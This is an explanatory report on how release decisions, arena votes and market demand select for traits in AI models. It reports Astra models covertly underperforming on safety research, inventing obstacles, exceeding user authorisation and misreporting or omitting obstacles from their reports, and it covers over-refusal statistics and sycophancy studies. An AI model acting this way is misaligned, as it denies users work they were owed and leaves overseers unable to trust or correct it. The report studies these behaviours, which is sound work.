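In November the company disclosed in its report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that Astra did worse work on some AI safety research without telling its users. According to extracts quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on matched coding tasks when the work was framed as safety research and 16% when framed as capabilities research. Sol showed essentially no gap.

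OpenAI's monitors had not flagged this behaviour as misalignment, so the number of flags could fall while the behaviour grew. As with GPT-4o, people using the model noticed a problem that the formal tests had missed. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* dates the discovery to 20 August, two weeks before the launch, when staff complained that Astra was abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. Around the time of the launch, the news site Transformer quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was sabotaging safety tasks it disliked.

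### When developers withhold or delay a model

A developer can decide not to release a model that falls short on safety, even when it has improved in other ways. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. The new model was less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. However, it sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

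These changes may be connected. A model that keeps going when a task is difficult may also keep going when it should stop and ask permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* presents the decision as a choice between persistence and staying within limits. One model is not enough to show that persistence and overstepping limits usually go together.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to its safety report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model resembled GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It had also become easier to jailbreak, which OpenAI partly fixed before release by adjusting which high-risk requests it refused. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly for inaccurate reporting, yet released GPT-6.2 despite a decline in a similar trait. The decline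 may have been smaller this time, or OpenAI may have been willing to accept a larger one, but outsiders would need both models' scores and the release threshold to tell.

Developers make some of these decisions before public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that the company first gave to a limited group of its own staff. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests, which changed what it selected for in the next round of use. It also improved the model's training and monitoring before restoring limited access.

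Anthropic announced two kinds of delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company had postponed some launches because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse. It had also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted this, and that the delay would continue if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

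If Anthropic releases the same weights later with better misuse filters, customers get a safer product, but the model's own tendencies stay the same. The delay in training could change those tendencies. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is improving its training data and reinforcement learning tasks, and will assess how major new methods affect safety and monitoring before using them. Anthropic would then be selecting training methods as well as finished models.

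### What public records cannot show

To calculate how strongly release decisions select for a trait, a researcher needs the trait's average among all the candidates and among the released models. Developers rarely disclose the candidates they discard. OpenAI had many versions of its April 2025 update, for example, but its two accounts of the update include no scores for the ones it rejected. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, but the newspaper's report did not name the tests.

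Delays are equally hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is finished. Anthropic also kept launching products, including Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The blog still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company's share prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Another delay became public only after it had ended, when Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June.

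The cases that developers disclose are unlikely to be typical. A company may gain some credit for withholding a deceptive model, but it has little reason to announce that it dropped a more honest version because users found it dull. Developers could therefore do this often and leave little public evidence of it.

Missing candidates can also distort the correlations between traits. Suppose a developer trains equal numbers of models that are capable and safe, capable but unsafe, safe but not capable, and neither. Capability and safety are uncorrelated among these candidates, but if the developer releases all except the last group, their correlation among the released models is −0.5. A researcher who saw only the released models would see a trade-off between capability and safety that came only from the developer's choice of what to release.

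Developers could reduce this problem by publishing rejected models' test scores and the reasons for rejecting them, without releasing the models themselves. Kumaresan and colleagues did this for several of their rejected checkpoints.

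## Which traits win when people compare two answers?

When a developer uses a public leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena to choose among versions of a model, the site's voters help make the choice. With enough votes on pairs of answers, researchers can estimate how much a trait such as length or refusal raises or lowers an answer's chance of winning.

### How votes become ratings

Most leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each AI model a strength, β. The chance that model A beats model B is

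P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A))

Two equally strong models each win half the time, and a lead of 0.7 doubles a model's odds of winning. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, and the site converts them into ratings:

rating = 1000 + 400β / ln 10

A model 400 points ahead has ten-to-one odds of winning a vote, and one 100 points ahead should win 64% of votes. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's own paper, says the operators adopted this method because it gives better statistical estimates.

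### Adding traits to the formula

A model's strength combines everything that voters like about it. To separate the effects of particular traits, researchers add terms for the differences between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁ΔL + γ₂ΔF + γ₃ΔT + γ₄ΔR)

Each Δ term is A's value minus B's for length, formatting, tone or refusal. ΔR is 1 if only A refuses, −1 if only B refuses and 0 otherwise.

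Suppose the coefficient for refusal, γ₄, is −0.7. Models A and B are equally strong and their answers are alike in length, formatting and tone, but A refuses. A's odds of winning fall from 1 to e^(−0.7), or about 0.5 (one win for every two losses), so its win rate falls from 50% to 33%. If A were strong enough to win 90% of the time without refusing, the same coefficient would reduce its win rate only to 82%.

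If fitness means winning votes, each γ acts as a selection gradient in slightly different units, because the formula holds the other measured traits constant. In an even contest, a small γ changes the win rate by about γ/4. Relative fitness is the win rate divided by its average of one half, so it changes by about γ/2. For refusal, this approximation gives −0.35, close to the exact −0.34.

These gradients apply to individual answers, so a model's overall win rate depends on how often it shows the trait. A model that refuses one prompt in ten would still win about 48% of votes against equally strong rivals that never refuse.

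### Length, formatting and tone

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same base model, then asked people at a conference and online to compare the models' answers. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

Longer answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text, so the 72% may partly reflect formatting. LMSYS, which ran Chatbot Arena at the time, introduced "style control" in *Does style matter?* (2024). This method adds terms for length and three kinds of formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two answers by their total, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a 20-token answer than in a 500-token one. Huang and colleagues used the same four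 features in both rounds of their experiment.

| Coefficient | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer, by this measure, wins 56% of otherwise even contests. Length mattered far more than formatting on Chatbot Arena. In the first round of RSI Arena, lists and bold text had larger coefficients than length, but the effect of bold text disappeared in the second round. The rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes, which makes it hard to separate the effects of traits that often appear together.

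In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models, collected by Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text than their rivals had 27% higher odds of winning. This fell to 19% after adjusting for other formatting, and to 11% after also adjusting for length and language. In the full analysis, longer answers had 8% higher odds of winning, and answers with a more varied vocabulary had 17% higher odds. A 17% increase in odds raises a 50% win rate to only 54%.

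All these estimates also adjust for each model's strength. Without that adjustment, the 11% for bold text becomes 29%, because popular models tend to use more bold text. Either the formatting helps make them popular, or better models happen to format more.

Style control can change a leaderboard a lot. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 French-ranked models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, while gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48. But there is no evidence that the adjusted ranking is a better measure of ability. Among 38 models with scores on a broad capability index, the ranking's correlation with the index was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after the full adjustment. A possible reason, LMSYS suggests, is that explaining the reasoning behind an answer can make it both longer and better. Holding length constant would then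 hide some real quality.

Voters also like enthusiasm. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later extension of the method, used an AI model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them. These win rates are not adjusted for other differences between the answers, so the enthusiastic ones may have been better in other ways too.

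### The refusal penalty

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 single-prompt comparisons from Chatbot Arena. A classifier separated ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as saying the model has no access to current prices.

| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
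| Ordinary | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

A technical refusal reduced the chance of winning by 21 percentage points and an ethical refusal by 37, after adjustment for the models involved, answer length and how closely the answers matched the prompt. Without ties or any adjustment, the win rates in the table correspond to coefficients of roughly −1.1 for technical refusals and −1.8 for ethical ones, both larger penalties than the −0.7 in the earlier example.

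However, ethical refusals made up only 2.7% of the answers. A model that refused that often would lose about one percentage point from its overall win rate (0.027 × 37), which a small improvement in its other answers could offset. The penalty matters more for products whose users often make risky requests. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) estimates from votes in the same arena that the stricter policies of proprietary models let weaker open models compete for risky prompts.

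Voters were somewhat more tolerant when the refusal seemed justified. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt as potentially harmful, and 7% when it did not. The tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Many of the refusals that voters penalised may therefore have been unnecessary.

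The wording of a refusal also affects how people judge it. An ethical refusal one standard deviation longer was 9 points more likely to win. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people to judge 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Giving general information without actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. A developer can therefore avoid much of the negative reaction to refusals without giving dangerous instructions.

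*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations and least satisfied with technical refusals. Selecting for satisfaction could therefore favour a model that invents an answer over one that admits it cannot help. Explaining the reason for an occasional refusal raised average satisfaction with the refusal from 1.23 to 1.91, but people given these explanations were still slightly less satisfied overall than those who met no refusals.

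### Human voters and AI judges

Developers often use an AI model as the judge because it is cheaper than collecting votes. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) gave the Chatbot Arena comparisons to two such judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. They declared far fewer ties than people did, which inflates the win rates calculated from their judgments, so the figures below exclude ties.

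| Share of decisive verdicts won | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The AI judges rated ethical refusals much more favourably than people did, but this was not true of technical refusals. Pasch attributes the difference to the judges' training, in which developers reward models for declining harmful requests. The judges' higher ratings could still be justified, because a refusal can protect someone other than the user. A developer that selects models with these judges would penalise ethical refusals less than one that selects by human votes. Both judges date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

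An AI judge can agree with people about which models are best but still value particular traits differently. WildBench, a test graded by an AI judge, ranked the ten models in the first round of RSI Arena almost exactly as human voters did, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation between a mathematics competition and the human rankings was only 0.10.

### Do people prefer flattery?

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) cites earlier research that traced sycophancy at least partly to preference data in which people rewarded agreeable answers. It is hard to tell from such data whether people liked the agreement itself. In more recent experiments, researchers vary how sycophantic a chatbot is and ask people what they think of it.

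*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict in which most human judges thought the user was in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either supported the user or did not. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

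People who had chatted with the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who had chatted with the other model. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic model still got higher ratings, so a developer who saw only the ratings would choose the model that gave worse advice.

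A slim majority of people choose a sycophantic chatbot over less flattering ones. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. They picked the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

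More flattery does not always make people rate a chatbot higher. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared a deliberately objective chatbot, an ordinary one and two with different levels of sycophancy. Average satisfaction was 3.76 for the objective chatbot and 4.41 for the ordinary one, with a similar gap in trust. But the ordinary chatbot did not differ significantly from either sycophantic version on satisfaction, trust or respect. This may be because ordinary chatbots already give most people as much validation as they want. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did.

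People may also dislike flattery that they notice. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people who saw a chatbot as obsequious tended to trust it less, while those who saw it as excited tended to trust it more. Uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust. If voters react the same way, they would select against obvious fawning but not against quiet agreement with their mistakes, which is harder to detect and may do more harm.

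### Do votes predict what users do next?

Using vote coefficients to predict which models will spread assumes that voters resemble customers and that people keep using what they vote for. Arena voters are volunteers, often enthusiasts, and many are testing the models rather than relying on the answers. They also see two answers side by side, whereas someone whose chatbot refuses a request may not know that a rival would have helped.

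Many votes also reflect first impressions. About 86% of the conversations in Pasch's original data had only one prompt. In the French data, one standard deviation more bold text went with 16% higher odds of winning after one prompt, but only 3% higher odds in longer conversations. For varied vocabulary, the increase was similar in both cases, at 16% and 14%. Bold text may matter less once people have read more, but users decide whether to continue, so the shorter and longer conversations may differ in other ways. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes an arena closer to ordinary use, which offers comparisons during ongoing chats and then encourages the user to switch to the winning model.

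Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured what people did after a refusal instead of how they voted. A chatbot's wording is partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it. Kireyev compared users who had sent nearly identical prompts and checked whether they wrote again after the first response. This approximates an experiment, although small differences in the prompts could still affect both whether the model refused and whether the user continued.

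In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal reduced the chance that the user wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, compared with 9.8 points for the January 2024 version. Both votes and behaviour therefore often show that refusals put users off, but the size of the effect varies widely.

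The effect of a refusal also depends on the users. The penalty for a refusal by GPT-4o was 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in a sample with more risky prompts. Users of Koala-13B, an early open model, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal. When Kireyev compared similar prompts, the gap fell to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant. People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the answer.

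Users may write again because they are dissatisfied. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the written replies to a refusal repeated or escalated the original request. Someone who argues with a chatbot for ten minutes looks engaged in the logs but might still cancel their subscription.

There is much less evidence about longer periods. Kireyev's measure covers a single conversation, and Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return, which may not predict whether they do. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT and found that some people lost trust or motivation after realising that its praise was empty, while others welcomed the support. To find out how often people change their minds about flattery, researchers would need to follow the same people from their first ratings to their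 later use. The French vote data cannot be used for this because they do not identify users.

### What changes when developers train on votes?

Votes affect future models most directly when developers use them for training. In the second round of RSI Arena, each AI agent received 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own model and had three days to improve it. Huang and colleagues then held a new vote, using NVIDIA's version of the same base model as a fixed point of comparison.

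Eight of the ten models improved relative to NVIDIA's after adjusting for style, and the median gain was 28 rating points. Scores on capability benchmarks barely changed, and those changes were not clearly related to gains in votes. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved most. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, although nobody had told the agent that voters preferred longer answers. Another model gained 98 points even though its answers stayed about the same length.

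One model, trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash, became much more willing to help with harmful requests. Its score on StrongREJECT, a test of such help, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The voters' preferences may not have caused the change, because the agents' original instructions did not mention safety and the agents could use other training data alongside the votes.

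## Which traits does the market for AI models reward?

People can vote for an answer for free, but they usually have to pay for a model they adopt, or at least spend time setting it up. Customers also choose a whole product and often keep it for months. Purchases may therefore favour different traits from votes, and purchases have more effect on what developers can afford to build next.

### What counts as success?

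Success in the market can mean tokens processed, subscriptions sold or contracts with businesses. For models whose weights are public, it can also mean downloads, or the number of new models that other people build from them. These measures can give different rankings, since one download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

Much of the public data on token use comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models through one connection. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives estimates of weekly use there, including for closed models, whose makers keep the weights private.

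| | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All models, trillion tokens | 7.49 | 58.00 |
| Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, trillion tokens | 4.61 | 13.19 |
| Those four companies' share | 62% | 23% |

The four companies' closed models processed nearly three times as many tokens in July as in January, but their share of all tokens fell. If fitness is the factor by which a share grows, theirs was only 0.37. The share matters more than the number of tokens for the average behaviour that OpenRouter's customers encounter, while the companies' ability to pay for new models depends on revenue.

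Shares of revenue can also differ from shares of tokens. In mid-2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, and open models averaged $0.23. If those prices had still applied in July 2026, and all other traffic had gone to open models, the four companies would have earned about 70% of the revenue from 23% of the tokens.

Token count is also a poor measure of fitness for studying some traits. A model can start using twice as many tokens for the same tasks without gaining a customer, so a researcher relying on this measure could conclude that the market rewards long answers even if customers dislike them.

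How AI assistants rank among consumers depends on the measure used. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Google's Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. But Claude was the main choice for 33% of coding tasks, and 34% of its users had a paid plan, compared with 18% of Gemini's.

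### Price, capability and newness

The most detailed study of demand is *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). It combines daily data from OpenRouter with records of how firms used models on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. It estimates the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in use that goes with a 1% rise in price.

Comparing models on the same day gave an elasticity of −0.55. This probably understates the effect of price, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use. The researchers therefore compared companies that host the same open model, using a regression of roughly this form:

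log(tokens) = ε log(price) + speed and other features + fixed effects

Here ε is the elasticity. The fixed effects remove everything that all hosts of a model share on a given day, along with each host's lasting advantages. With these effects included, the estimate was −1.11, with a standard error of 0.22. Some of this sensitivity to price may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers' choices, since OpenRouter can choose the host automatically, partly by price.

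*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a report by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, found a much weaker relationship between price and use across different models. Models priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use. Like the −0.55 figure, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of price from that of quality. Customers may also switch readily between hosts of the same model but be reluctant to change models.

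Customers were willing to pay for something besides benchmark results. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same score on an index of eight benchmarks. Yet open models' share of tokens rose only from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, and fell back to 25% by December. Customers may have valued reliability, support, privacy or abilities that the index does not measure.

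Demand for capability also varied by task. In late 2025, the models people used for programming had an average index score of 0.51, while those they used for translation averaged 0.32. The best available model scored above 0.7, but about 90% of tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less, so cheaper models were evidently good enough for many tasks.

New models spread quickly. The ten most used models of December 2025 accounted for about 60% of tokens on OpenRouter, and none of them had existed in February. An earlier study, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), found that use of a new model typically rises fast and settles within weeks.

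Many of these customers stay with the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models barely changed. These customers accepted any change in the model's caution that came with the upgrade. By contrast, Google's cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to attract new use without taking much from other models.

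Neither of the two large studies estimates the effect of safety behaviour. Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to the text of prompts or answers, so they could not count refusals or false statements. Demirer and colleagues' regressions include price, speed and the amount of text a model can handle, but no measure of safety. Their best method for isolating the effect of price compares hosts of the same model. Because a model behaves much the same across hosts, this method would also remove the effect of most safety traits.

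### How easily do customers switch?

If customers find it hard to switch models, a trait can get worse without driving many of them away. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* lists obstacles such as losing a chat history or having to reconnect a coding tool to a company's systems. Customers may still switch if the saving is large enough. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

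Most users of a model on OpenRouter leave within months. Aubakirova and colleagues found that even in unusually loyal groups, such as those who began using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, only about 40% of users were still active in the fifth month. They suggest that these users stayed because the model was the first to solve a particular problem for them. Later groups left faster. A developer that makes a model less honest after gaining loyal users may therefore lose few of them at first, though the change could still put off new users.

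Customers can also use several models at once. Among firms on Azure, just over half used only one model in a given month, and most of the others relied on one model for more than 90% of their use. Azure offered a limited selection, so firms may have used other models elsewhere. In Zou's survey, 43% of people chose different main assistants for different tasks. After a refusal, these people may take one kind of request to a rival but keep their subscription, so the loss would not show up in subscriber counts.

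### Would customers pay for safety?

Customers say they would pay for privacy, which researchers have studied more directly than safe behaviour. Zou asked each person to make six choices between two imaginary subscriptions, or neither. The subscriptions varied in price and in three features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. The value of a feature in dollars is

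willingness to pay = effect of the feature / effect of a $1 price cut

People valued a guarantee that no human would read their conversations at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46, and keeping their chats out of training at $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of the guarantee against human readers rose to $15.24.

These figures come from choices that involved no real payment, and Zou left out the cases where people chose neither subscription. People did less to protect their privacy in practice. More than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant's developer trained on their chats.

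The way a company describes a risk can matter as much as its size. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 610 people in which a known 30% risk of a data leak did not reduce adoption of a personalised AI system, but an uncertain risk of 10–50% did. Participants also paid more for privacy labels than the protection was worth.

Safe behaviour is harder to sell than privacy because customers can't easily check it. A buyer can read a company's promises about data before subscribing, but may use its model for years without discovering that the model sometimes hides its mistakes. Economists use the term "credence good" for a product whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. The market may therefore reward a model's reputation for safety more than its actual safety.

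People who pay for AI most often cite capability as their reason. In a German survey of 1,003 people, reported in heise's *Survey: Few private users pay for AI*, two thirds of those who paid did so to get more powerful models. Better data protection was another reason.

Businesses have more expertise and more to lose. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed technology chiefs at 100 of the world's largest companies for a16z. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, more than a third preferred closed models, citing faster improvement, a shortage of in-house experts and data security. Banks and hospitals also need a supplier they can hold legally responsible. A contract can provide that however honest the model is, so a business's preference for a trusted supplier is weak evidence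 that it values safe behaviour in the model.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Many users protested, and some described losing a companion. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

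The protest suggests that some people valued GPT-4o's warmth enough to pay for it. But OpenAI had withdrawn several familiar models without notice, which disrupted people's work as well as their relationships with the chatbot. The system that chose between fast and slow versions of GPT-5 also failed on launch day, so the new model seemed less capable than it was. Someone who disliked GPT-5 for that reason would have complained however warm it was.

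The 0.1% figure is equally hard to interpret. After GPT-4o returned, only subscribers could select it, and they had to choose it over the default. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Newer and more capable models were also available by then. The figure therefore probably understates how common the preference for GPT-4o was. The protest overstates it, because satisfied users had no reason to write in.

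OpenAI also had reasons to retire GPT-4o that were unrelated to its popularity. Families had sued the company over conversations with the model, and maintaining old models costs money. The retirement shows that a developer can stop offering a trait even while some customers are still asking for it.

### Character.AI's lawsuits and bankruptcy

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, and investors once valued it at more than $1 billion. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the company, and other families later sued too. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chats in late 2025 and announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

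The company's bankruptcy had several possible causes besides customers leaving because the characters were unsafe. Families and courts imposed costs on the company, and the restriction on minors removed some users regardless of what they thought of the product. Google had also hired the company's founders in 2024, and rivals offered similar characters. The bankruptcy alone is not enough to tell how much each of these contributed, or to conclude that the market punished a harmful product.

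Demand for this kind of conversation remained large. Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay and storytelling made up more than half of all use of open models on OpenRouter in 2025. Character.AI's service may also survive. In December 2026 a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, and the company said the service would continue. Legal pressure can therefore ruin a developer without removing its product, although the new owner will know how much the previous owner's problems cost.

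### Anthropic's growth

Anthropic presents itself as focused on safety, and it has grown quickly. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that 44% of the large companies in an a16z survey used Anthropic's models by December 2025. If these companies chose Claude because it was safer, the market would be rewarding safety.

Coding ability is a simpler explanation for much of this growth. On OpenRouter, programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's use. Customers could also buy Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and many used it in Claude Code, a coding tool whose quality depends on much more than the model.

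Programmers' later choices fit this explanation. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers widely preferred Anthropic's models until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap and fast coding model, in August 2025. It quickly took the lead in programming on OpenRouter. Customers who cared mainly about Anthropic's approach to safety would have had little reason to switch.

Zou's survey offers some evidence that trust helped Anthropic. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher. But this trust seems to come more from using Claude than from its reputation. Of people who had heard of Claude but did not use it, 41% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT and Gemini, the figures among non-users were 54% and 60%.

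Anthropic's safety message, then, had not given Claude an unusually good reputation among consumers who had never used it. Its users may have trusted it because it behaved well, because it was good at their work, or because people who already trusted it were more likely to start using it. Safety training could also have made Claude more reliable at coding, in which case capability and safety would not be competing explanations for that trust.

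### Courts, regulators and defaults

Courts can select against a trait that customers like. Suppose that each year flattery earns a developer an extra $2 per user but contributes to the death of one user in a million. If every death led to damages of $10 million, the expected cost would be $10 per user, and flattery would lose money. If only one death in ten led to damages, the cost would fall to $1 and flattery would be profitable again. The strength of this selection depends on whether families find out what the chatbot said and can prove that it contributed to the death.

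Lawsuits also favour developers that avoid visible harm, which is not always the same as avoiding harm. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly worse advice may never lead to a case that a lawyer would take. A developer worried about liability could also make a model refuse every question about suicide, including some it could have answered helpfully.

Regulators usually set a threshold that models must meet, as developers' release tests do. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), prepared for a legislative commission in Virginia, concluded that companies had not shown enough voluntary commitment to safety and that legislators should act. Other rules select models by traits of the company that makes them. For example, Chinese firms must cooperate with their country's intelligence services, which can rule them out as suppliers to a foreign bank even if the bank's staff rate their models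 highly.

People often use a model they did not choose. In Zou's survey, 35% of people had used Microsoft's Copilot in the past month, but it was the main assistant for only 4%. Among its users with paid plans, 72% had one through an employer or school. An employer may want a model that keeps records and follows instructions, while an employee might prefer one that is pleasant to talk to. Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* similarly argues that armed forces will select for obedience, while consumers select for usefulness and flattery.

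Software can also choose which host runs an open model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that 77% of default settings for routing requests between hosts gave priority to performance, such as speed. A host slowed by extra safety checks would lose traffic under these settings, even if no customer objected to the checks.

Each of these choices also covers a bundle. Customers of an AI coding tool, for example, get a model, the program that runs it, connections to other software, a price and a contract. If the tool with the most cautious model also has the best connections, its sales will make caution look popular. Customers can also choose only from the bundles on sale. Dasaratha, Ortner and Zhu (2025) showed in a theoretical study, *Markets for Models*, that a company selling predictions may offer a less suitable model to keep a competitor out of the market.

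### How to isolate a safety trait's effect on adoption

A randomised A/B test could show whether customers reward a safety trait, such as admitting when a task is unfinished, provided the versions differ only in that trait. Such versions can be difficult to make because preference training tends to change several traits at once. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind experiment with 530 people, in which participants preferred models fine-tuned on people's ratings. These models were more sycophantic, more eager to form relationships and wordier than the original, so the overall preference can't show which of these changes people wanted.

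Three groups of new customers would be enough:

1. The first gets the ordinary model.
2. The second gets the more honest model, with no announcement.
3. The third gets the more honest model and an accurate description of how it differs.

Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the behaviour itself, and comparing the second and third shows the effect of telling people about it. If only the description attracted customers, developers would have reason to advertise honesty but less reason to improve it beyond what the claim required.

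The outcome should be whether customers keep using and paying for the model after six months or more, since first impressions may not last. Such a study has to be large. Suppose 40% of customers normally stay for six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point, the number needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.01² ≈ 38,000

A large consumer chatbot would easily have enough users for this. With business customers, the developer would have to put everyone at a firm in the same group, because colleagues share tools and compare results. If each firm had 50 users, and decisions within a firm had a correlation of 0.05, each group would need about 130,000 people in 2,600 firms.

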